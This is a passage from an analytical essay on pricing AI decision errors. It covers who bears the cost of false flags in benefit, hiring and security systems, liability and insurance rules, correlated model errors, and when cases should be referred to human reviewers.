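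The incentive is even worse if the agency keeps money that honest claimants never recover. Suppose a wrongly stopped claim is also worth €3,000. If the claimant gives up, the agency saves €3,000 and spends only €100 on the work. False flags cost the agency money overall only if more than about 97% of wrongly refused claimants get their payments back. In Medicare Advantage, people challenged only 11.5% of refusals. Below the 97% threshold, a wrongful refusal costs the agency less than a correct payment, so its cheapest policy is to flag every claim. Few agencies would do this openly, but a manager with a savings target has little reason to find out how many refusals were wrong.

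An organisation can also be too lax about errors when others bear part of the cost. Jaguar Land Rover was expected to bear only a little over half the estimated cost of the 2025 cyberattack on it. If a company counted only half the cost of each missed intrusion, an alert would have to be about twice as likely to be real before the company checked it.

### How much of the harm comes back?

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or AI system has the lowest "risk-adjusted" cost. It divides the risk of using AI into reliability, compliance and reputation, and weights each by the organisation's own exposure. This is a plausible description of how a company chooses, but such a company counts harm to outsiders only if it leads to a penalty, a claim or bad publicity for the company itself.

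In the benefit example, if the agency had to bear 10% of the €4,000 that a false flag costs a claimant, each false flag would cost the agency €500. Its threshold would rise from 3.2% to 14%, and it would still gain €2.35 million from the software. At the present setting, it would stop using the software only if its share exceeded 22%. It would choose the right threshold only if it bore the full €4,000.

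The share is often low because the victim must discover the error, the law must recognise the harm, the victim must make a claim, and the claim must succeed. If each of these has an even chance, only about 6% of victims receive anything. To give the agency the right incentive, a court would then have to award each successful claimant 16 times the harm.

People harmed by an AI error can sometimes get compensation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger had a record of the conversation, the loss was easy to calculate, and the tribunal was cheap to use. Someone whom software has scored without their knowledge has none of these advantages.

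Compensation shifts the cost of an error from the claimant to the agency but doesn't remove it. If the agency paid each wrongly flagged claimant €4,000, the total cost of a false flag would still be €4,100, plus the cost of handling the compensation claim. An estimate of the total harm should therefore count either the claimant's loss or the compensation for it, but not both.

### Europe's new product liability rules

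From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union will have a clearer right to compensation when defective software injures them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after that date, so most software already in use will stay under the 1985 rules.

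The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. "Pure economic loss", meaning lost money without any injury or damage, does not trigger liability by itself, and neither does discrimination. The table applies these rules to the kinds of error in the earlier examples.

| Error | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
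|---|---|
| A medical system's mistake makes a patient's condition worse | Possibly, because this is a personal injury |
| A benefit screen stops an honest claimant's income | Not for the lost money alone, but possibly for a resulting psychological illness |
| Hiring software rejects a qualified applicant | Not for lost wages or discrimination alone |
| A security product misses an attack that stops a factory | No, because only natural persons can claim |
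| A security product misses an attack that wipes someone's family photographs | Possibly, because these are private data |

The directive also puts the cost on the manufacturer, who may not be the one who chooses the threshold. If an agency buys software to screen benefit claims and sets the threshold for flagging them at 3.2%, an injured claimant would normally sue the supplier under the directive. The supplier could respond by raising its price or limiting the settings a customer can choose, but these would influence the agency only indirectly. The agency could itself count as a manufacturer if it developed the software for its own use, substantially modified it or put its own name on it.

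A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, but this rule does not cover losses outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. It also points out that the directive would make a company that sells an agent under its own brand pay for injuries but not for lost money. Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

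A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue under national rules on fault, partly by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies have built parts of a system. For now, a claimant who has lost only money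 must rely on national law, which varies by country.

### Workday and the problem of proof

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known American court case on who pays for AI errors in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. An employer may never notice a wrongful rejection, because it still fills the job, and most of the harm falls on the applicant.

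The case has continued despite several attempts to end it. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job were in other states. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in work history, to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

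The judge will next decide whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break it up. Workday also opposed broader classes that it thinks could include millions of applicants. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the age claim will become individual lawsuits if Workday succeeds. Few people could afford to sue over a single rejection, so applicants would bear most of the losses from any wrongful rejections.

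Workday's arguments also show how hard these errors are to prove. An applicant who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether software caused it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Each employer decides which features to switch on. Workday argues that the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. It adds that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in the age claim. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

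Employers can't assume that the supplier will pay. A lawyer quoted by Sellers warns that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers liable for their suppliers' mistakes. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. But even a complete victory for Mobley would cover only discrimination. An applicant rejected because software misread a date on a CV also loses the job, but US law generally offers them no remedy.

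In a similar case in health insurance, families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short care for Medicare Advantage members after they left hospital. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. The families put the algorithm's error rate at about 90%, based on how many appeals succeed, but that figure covers only the refusals people challenged.

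### Fines

A fine changes the threshold only if it rises with the number of wrongful decisions or the harm they do. Many AI rules set fines on some other basis. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission and publish a yearly bias audit and to notify applicants. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. An employer that meets these requirements complies with the law even if its software rejects many good applicants.

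Enforcement is also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. If an employer has a 1% chance of paying $1,500, the expected cost is $15, much less than the price of an audit.

Another weakness of fines on public bodies is that the money moves from one public account to another. The Dutch data protection authority's €2.75 million fine over the childcare benefit model came to less than €70 for each parent the government has recognised as a victim. The political consequences were far larger, but came years after most of the harm. The EU's AI Act allows much bigger fines, but Stanciuc notes that lawmakers have delayed a core part of it.

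### Insurance

Insurance could put a price on errors before they happen. An insurer that measured how often a system was wrong could charge more for a worse one, which would give the customer a reason to improve it. However, a liability policy pays only what the customer legally owes, so its premium won't reflect losses that the law leaves with victims. A flat premium can even weaken an organisation's incentive to reduce errors, because it pays the same premium however many it makes.

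Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, and some may still cover losses it causes. For example, a cyber or property policy might pay if a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). But insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, including an "absolute" one from Berkley. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. More and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use these forms by July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

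The wording of the definition will matter in a dispute. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as covering any trained system able to "create content or responses". A language model that writes case notes is clearly covered. A fraud classifier that produces only a score probably isn't, but an insurer could argue that a score is a response. If an office uses both together and a claimant is harmed, the parties may have to work out which system caused the harm.

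General liability policies mainly cover injury and damage, so professional liability policies, which can cover a client's financial losses, matter more for wrongful refusals. AI exclusions are spreading through both types, and most customers haven't checked whether they are still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, who believes insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in the problem, but others describe the same confusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create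 "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

Insurance exclusions make an organisation pay for its own errors, which gives it a good reason to be careful if it has enough money to pay. But a small supplier without insurance may go bankrupt after a large claim, leaving its victims with little or nothing.

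Some insurers do sell cover written for AI. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a system performs worse than the insurer expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy rewards a company for maintaining its system's accuracy. It would pay nothing for the 4,900 false flags in the benefit example, because that software is expected to wrongly flag 5% of honest claims.

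### When blame makes managers too cautious

Although the organisation has so far suffered too little from its errors, a manager can also suffer too much, because a mistake by an AI system may attract more blame than the same mistake by a member of staff. In the version of the benefit example where payments continue during the check, the software makes everyone together €3.3 million better off. If the manager expects each false flag to bring embarrassment that feels as bad as losing another €680, the software will no longer seem worth using. The public then loses the €3.3 million, and nobody blames the manager because undetected fraud doesn't get reported.

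Software engineering offers some evidence of this. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 months in which WhatsApp used AI to write and repair code, with engineers accepting more than 3,000 of its changes. The researchers observed similar bug rates in AI and human code. Yet coworkers usually blamed a person's error on the circumstances but saw an AI error as a failure of the whole approach. This created pressure to check AI code more strictly than human code.

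Reviewers also disagreed about who was responsible. Some approved AI changes as if they were harmless routine edits for which nobody would hold them liable. Others assumed they would take all the blame, which gave them a reason to avoid complicated changes, where their expertise would have been most useful. Mao and colleagues recommend making reviewers explicitly responsible for the AI code they approve. They point out that 83% of the AI's repairs to one unsafe feature succeeded when dedicated reviewers handled them, compared with 31% for another type of repair that many different people reviewed. But the difference in repair type, rather than the reviewers, may explain the gap.

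These observations come from the tool's developers at one company, and a bug in a messaging app is usually less serious than a wrongly stopped benefit. The colleagues' suspicion was also partly reasonable, because software repeats its mistakes, as Michigan's fraud system did with its weekly averages. A manager who discovers an AI error is therefore right to ask how many other cases it has affected. Suspicion becomes a bias if the manager abandons the system without finding out, or never asks the same question about a mistake in the staff's training manual.

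Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the error. A benefits agency can wrongly refuse people for years without being blamed, until a scandal brings all the blame at once. Managers who took too little care before the scandal may reject useful software after it. In child protection, by contrast, a manager who fears blame has reason to flag too many families, because newspapers report the death of a child whom the service failed to protect far more often than an investigation that needlessly frightened a family.

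## How can an organisation estimate costs that are hard to price?

An organisation can often choose the right setting for a system without an exact price for each error, because it only has to know whether the cost is above or below the point where its decision would change. This helps with errors such as a false accusation of fraud, where nobody can put an exact price on the harm to the person accused. Lee and colleagues warn against putting a money value on every factor in intrusion detection, and their warning applies well beyond that field.

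### The parts of an error's cost

The benefit example used an assumed loss of €4,000 for an honest claimant whose payments stop immediately. An agency could build a figure like this from parts that are easier to estimate separately (the values are again invented).

| Part | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Severity | €250 a week in interest, late fees and hardship |
| Time to discovery | 8 weeks |
| Time to repair | 4 more weeks, so the error lasts 12 weeks |
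| Reversibility | 5% chance of a lasting harm, such as losing a home, valued at €20,000 |
| Cost of repair | €100 in staff time |
| Number of people | 4,900 |

The cost for each person is

severity × duration + chance of lasting harm × its cost + cost of repair

which comes to €3,000 + €1,000 + €100 = €4,100, or €20.1 million for all 4,900 people.

Because severity and duration multiply, finding errors sooner can save a lot. Halving the time to discovery would save €1,000 a person, as much as preventing every lost home. A risk form that scores each part from 1 to 5 and adds up the scores would hide this. Increasing the duration from one week to 50 might add four points, although it makes the temporary harm 50 times as large. The parts also affect each other. Late discovery adds victims, as with the faulty benefit rule, and harm to many people takes longer to repair.

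The agency will be unsure about some of these values. If severity could be from €100 to €500 a week, and the chance of a lasting harm from 1% to 10%, a claimant's loss could be from €1,400 to €8,000. The screen at its present setting was worth using only if that loss was below about €880. Even the lowest estimate is well above that, so the agency already knows it should not stop payments immediately because of these flags.

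### Asking for the ratio directly

An organisation can compare errors without pricing each one by asking the people who make the decision how many false flags they would accept to avoid one miss. Vickers and Elkin built a method on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment, because this threshold shows how the patient weighs the two errors.

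*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which implies a risk threshold of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The wording of the question matters, because a doctor who would accept ten unnecessary biopsies, rather than ten in total, would have a ratio of 10.

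The threshold then goes into a formula for net benefit, where t is the threshold and n is the number of patients:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last term, t / (1 − t), is 1 divided by the cost ratio. It converts false positives into the number of true positives they cancel out. In the guide's example, 10% of men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, that makes 40 true positives and 90 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, the 90 false positives cancel out 10 true positives, which leaves a net benefit of 30 per 1,000. The test is as good as one that finds 30 cancers and leads to no unnecessary biopsies.

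| Threshold | Cost ratio | Net benefit per 1,000: biopsy everyone | Net benefit per 1,000: use the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 53 | 35 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 18 |

Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit of zero. A doctor who is very worried about missing a cancer should therefore skip the test and biopsy everyone, while the other two doctors should use the test.

An organisation can quickly find the cost ratios at which the answer changes. Like the benefit screen, the test beats doing nothing only if its precision is above the threshold. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, adds that a model beats treating everybody when the share of positives among the people it did *not* flag is below the threshold. Here the precision is 40 out of 130, or 31%, and 60 of the 870 unflagged men (6.9%) have a dangerous cancer. The test is therefore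 worth using at any threshold between those two figures, or any cost ratio between about 2.3 and 13.5, so two doctors who put the ratio at 4 and 12 can still agree to use it.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) found this with real data in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. They studied 740 men with a suspicious blood test, about a quarter of whom had cancer, and guessed that most men would want a biopsy once their risk of cancer reached a level between 10% and 40%. Across that whole range, using their model to decide who should have a biopsy did better than giving one to everyone or to no one.

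The method is still uncommon even in parts of medicine. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, calls it the exception in that field. It is also weaker outside medicine, because the person who answers may not suffer from the errors. A patient's answer reflects both kinds of error because the patient suffers from both, whereas the official who sets the threshold for a benefit screen suffers from neither, and claimants bear most of the external cost. An agency should therefore put the same question to claimants and to fraud investigators, and expect a wide range of answers.

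### Testing a range of ratios

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, offer a way to deal with such a range. They draw each system as a straight line on a graph. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and combines the base rate b with the two costs:

x = b × C_FN / (b × C_FN + (1 − b) × C_FP)

At the left edge only false positives matter, and at the right edge only misses do. The height of the line is the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost, which is the cost of getting every case wrong:

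height = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false alarm rate

The system's line starts at its false alarm rate and ends at its miss rate. The line for flagging nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. At any point, the lowest line shows which option costs least.

The benefit screen has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. Suppose the software also has a stricter setting, which wrongly flags only 1% of honest claims but misses half the fraud. With 2% of claims fraudulent, the lines cross at these cost ratios:

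| Cost of a missed fraud divided by cost of a false flag | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.98 | Flag nothing |
| 0.98 to 6.5 | Strict setting |
| 6.5 to 233 | Present setting |
| Above 233 | Flag everything |

If payments stop at once, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.37 as a claimant's loss rises from €1,400 to €8,000. The present setting is never the cheapest in that range. The strict setting is better than having no checks only if a claimant loses less than about €2,960. The agency should therefore study whether the typical loss is above or below €3,000, but needn't spend money on learning whether it is €5,000 or €8,000.

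If payments continue during the check, the loss might be between €100 and €600, which puts the ratio between 15 and 4.3. Across that range, both settings are better than having no checks, so the agency can start with either and refine the choice later.

Sometimes one system's line is below another's everywhere, so no estimate of the costs could change the choice between them. The graph can also show that a system isn't worth using at all. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published experiment on sonar signals that had tested classifiers at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, giving every case the same label would have had a lower cost than using the classifiers, but the usual way of reporting results made this easy to overlook.

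Like the cost ratio, a cost curve contains no absolute costs, so it can help an organisation set a threshold for one system but can't show which of two systems does more harm.

### What incident records can add

An organisation's own records are the obvious place to start when estimating absolute costs. They can provide the number of people affected, the time to discovery and the hours of staff time, which are half of the estimates in the first table. They are much less useful for estimating severity and lasting harm.

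Public records also contain little information. Writing for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) say in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents. The main public databases rely on volunteers and describe incidents inconsistently, and company filings mention AI risks too generally to reveal much about how often anything goes wrong. Alfi and Cone propose standard categories for direct and indirect costs in US finance, but have not yet tested them with people in the industry.

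Insurance claims would be better evidence, because someone has checked and valued each one, but few exist for large AI failures. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), the only way to estimate how AI losses cluster in a catastrophe is by analogy with events such as cloud outages.

A record with no disasters also doesn't rule out a risk large enough to matter. If an agency reviews 300 wrongly stopped claims and finds that nobody lost a home, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty reviews of this size would find no cases. If each lost home costs €20,000, a 1% rate adds an average of €200 per false flag, twice the cost of the staff time.

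### The people an organisation never hears from

Even with more records, an organisation often cannot tell whether a decision was right, because the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can see whether a defendant commits another crime only if a judge released that person, so past records lack this outcome for detained defendants, even though a risk tool is supposed to predict it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem with loans and with school and job applications.

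Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and refuses 300. It will learn how many of the 700 borrowers default, but not how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. That number could be anything from 0 to 300, and few of those refused will complain. The lender might assume that they would have behaved like borrowers with similar records, but that assumption fails if loan officers refused people because of something they noticed and did not write down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem with a judge who knows more than the data contain, and can then offer only a range of possible answers.

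The direct remedy is to accept some of these people at random. If the lender approved 30 of the 300 and 24 repaid, it could estimate that about 240 of the 300 would have repaid, with a margin of roughly 190 to 270. The cost of this estimate is the money lost on the loans that default. If the lender assigns cases to staff at random, a cheaper option is to compare strict officers with lenient ones, because the lenient officers accept some people whom the strict ones would have refused, and the lender can see whether those people repay.

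Neither remedy works everywhere. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken up, and no hospital could continue or withdraw treatment at random to find out. The researchers instead used experts' judgements of what would have happened. This is reasonable when there is no alternative, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw life support.

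The errors an organisation can see depend on what it does after the AI flags a case. If staff investigate, as in a good fraud unit, they discover false positives but never see most misses. If the flag leads straight to a refusal, they see misses, such as loans that go bad, but not false positives. An organisation that sets its threshold from recorded losses alone will therefore tend to refuse too many people.

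### When errors happen together

An average can also mislead even when every error is known, because software repeats its mistakes. Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 claims a year, and each error costs €4,000. The first makes independent errors at a rate of 0.5%. The second makes 40 errors in most years, but in one year in 100 a shared flaw raises the number to 1,040. Both average 50 errors a year, or €200,000. A useful way to compare them is by tail loss, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of years and which financial firms call expected shortfall.

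| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a typical year | about 50 | 40 |
| Average errors a year | 50 | 50 |
| Average loss a year | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Errors in the worst 1% of years | about 70 | 1,040 |
| Tail loss | about €280,000 | €4.16 million |

The averages are identical, but the second system's tail loss is about 15 times as large. Someone who compared ten years of records would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad year, and in that case would conclude that the second system was better.

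Even €4.16 million is probably too low. If staff can correct 20 cases a week, they would need a year to correct 1,040, and the average victim would wait 26 weeks for a correction instead of four. At €250 a week, the extra wait adds an average of €5,500 to each €4,000 loss.

A very small correlation is enough to cause this. For N decisions with an error rate p and an average correlation ρ between any two errors, Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, gives the variance of the number of errors as

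N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.5%, raising the correlation between errors (ρ) from 0 to 0.02 increases the standard deviation from 7 errors to 100. Hatmi, a Cambridge student writing for a risk management prize, also simulated a firm of 200 employees who increasingly defer to the same AI. Average errors fell by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. The mean loss was 500 units and the 99th percentile was 1,714. These results illustrate the danger but don't measure it, because they depend on Hatmi's assumptions, including that a crisis occurs in 8% of quarters and makes the AI less reliable.

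#### Do different models make different mistakes?

Recent measurements suggest that language models often fail on the same cases, which would make buying from several suppliers a weaker defence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

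Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. For k models with an average error correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so together they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some items were ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of their poor performance as a panel.

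An average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 8%, but an organisation that relied on the pairwise figure would probably underestimate how often every model fails at once.

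These are test questions, and errors in benefit or fraud decisions may be less closely related. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. A second supplier still helps if the first one's service fails, but it protects against wrong answers much less than the number of suppliers suggests. For agents built on the same base model, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends simply adding up their tail losses. Ten services that could each lose €1 million in a bad year would then count as a possible loss of €10 million.

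#### One applicant, many employers

Correlated errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. The software recommended rejecting 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four. If each application had independently faced the overall 42% chance of rejection, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is also more than chance would produce.

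In an earlier experiment with 108 large US companies, which did not share one screening system, Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess. They also estimated that an applicant would need about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The data don't show how many rejections were mistakes, since some applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

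Language models could have a similar effect. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. However, the number of jobs stays the same whichever software firms use. In a second simulation, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from.

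How much a wrongful rejection harms an applicant depends on what other organisations do. An applicant who is turned down for one job can apply for another. But if every employer uses the same flawed score, the same error can keep that person out of work for months, and no employer would see this in its own records.

### Should some harms have no price?

Some people object to estimating these costs at all, because they hold that certain harms, such as accusing an innocent person of fraud, are wrongs that no savings can justify. Adding up costs allows small gains for many taxpayers to outweigh the ruin of one claimant, who did nothing to deserve it and never agreed to the trade-off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel about hiring. She argues that people whom one algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject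 that arrangement if a feasible and cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different ones. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the arrangement raises total welfare.

The usual argument for estimating these costs is that every decision threshold already implies how bad one error is relative to another, even if nobody states it. Vickers and colleagues point out in their guide that nobody can use a model to make decisions without a threshold. An agency can avoid all false accusations only by accusing nobody. If it requires 95% certainty before alleging fraud, it is acting as if a false accusation were 19 times as bad as a missed fraud. If it refuses to discuss that ratio, it still uses the ratio to make decisions, but nobody can challenge it.

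I think that reply is incomplete, and many defenders of rights would agree, because they can accept that a threshold implies a ratio and still deny that costs should determine the threshold.

Minimising cost and protecting a right can lead to different thresholds when the costs change. Suppose a missed fraud costs €3,000 and the agency values a false accusation at €57,000, which gives the 95% threshold. If the typical fraud grows to €30,000, minimising cost lowers the threshold to 66%, and the agency may accuse people on much weaker evidence. Someone who believes people have a right not to be accused without strong evidence would keep the threshold at 95%, because a larger fraud does not make the claimant more likely to be guilty.

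A middle position is to minimise cost within fixed limits. One version is the Neyman–Pearson criterion from statistics, which Drummond and Holte apply to classifiers in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*. The organisation sets the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then chooses the setting that catches the most positives without exceeding that rate.

Suppose the benefits agency keeps paying during checks, so that a false flag costs €300 in total, and decides to flag no more than 1% of honest claimants. It must then use the strict setting, which would raise the cost of errors from €2.67 million under the present setting to €3.29 million. The limit costs about €624,000 and spares 3,920 honest people a flag, or about €159 for each person spared. The agency can publish and defend that figure without claiming that a false flag is worth €159.

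A cap on the false positive rate limits how many innocent people the agency flags, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence against any one of them is strong. At the strict setting, the software flags only 1% of honest claimants, but because fraud is rare, 980 of its 1,980 flags are wrong. To protect claimants' right not to be accused on weak evidence, the agency needs a minimum standard of evidence for each accusation. If a flag falls short of that standard, the agency can investigate further while the payments continue.

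## When should the system act alone, and when should a person decide?

A person should decide a case when a review costs less than the errors it is likely to prevent. This usually means software handles the clear cases and staff review the uncertain ones. How many cases should go to staff depends on how good they are at reviewing them, and reviewers in experiments often accepted the software's mistakes. For AI agents, the choice also depends on whether anyone can undo an action and how many people it affects.

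### A third choice

Under the threshold formula, a system either acts or leaves a case alone. A third option is referral, which means passing the case to a person. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. Researchers now call this the reject option.

Let r be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. As before, leaving a case alone costs p × C_FN on average and acting on it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Referring it costs r whatever the truth turns out to be. Referral is therefore cheapest when

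r < p × C_FN and r < (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving both for p gives the band of cases to refer:

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP

The system should leave the case alone below the band and act above it. If both errors cost 1 and a review costs 0.2, the band runs from 20% to 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need exact probabilities outside the band. For example, it acts whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

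As reviews become more expensive, the two limits move towards each other. They meet at the ordinary threshold, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), when r reaches

C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

If there are two possible errors and each costs 1, no case is worth referring to a person once a referral costs 0.5 or more. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains this limit as the average cost of guessing at random.

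Chow also derived how errors fall as referrals rise. Suppose both kinds of error cost 1, and r drops slightly below 0.2, so the system refers another 100 cases. Each had about a 20% chance of error, so reviewing them prevents about 20 errors. Reviewing the 100 cases the system is least sure about prevents almost 50, because each has nearly a 50% chance of error.

### A blocked computer and a stopped benefit

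The table applies the rule to two invented cases. In the first, security software can cut a workstation off from the network. In the second, an agency can stop a benefit immediately. If the claimant is honest, this costs the claimant and the agency €4,100 in total, as in the earlier example.

| | Blocking a workstation | Stopping a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | €30 | €50 |
| Cost of a false positive | €40 | €4,100 |
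| Cost of a miss | €20,000 | €3,000 |
| Threshold without referral | 0.2% | 57.7% |
| Refer between | 0.15% and 25% | 1.7% and 98.8% |
| Review cost at which the band vanishes | €39.92 | €1,732 |

If a workstation has a 10% chance of being under attack, leaving it alone costs €2,000 on average, blocking it costs €36 and a review costs €30, so a review is the cheapest option. At 50%, blocking costs only €20 on average, so the software should block the machine without asking anyone, even though half of such blocks will be mistakes. But when a benefit claim has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, stopping the payment costs €2,050 on average and continuing it costs €1,500, so a €50 review is much cheaper than either.

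The workstation calculation assumes that an attack does no extra damage while the alert waits for a reviewer. If the delay adds €1,000 to the cost of each real attack, the top of the band falls from 25% to just under 1%, and the software should block almost everything it would otherwise have referred. Delay matters less for the benefit, because the agency can keep paying during the review and lose only a few more payments if the claim is fraudulent.

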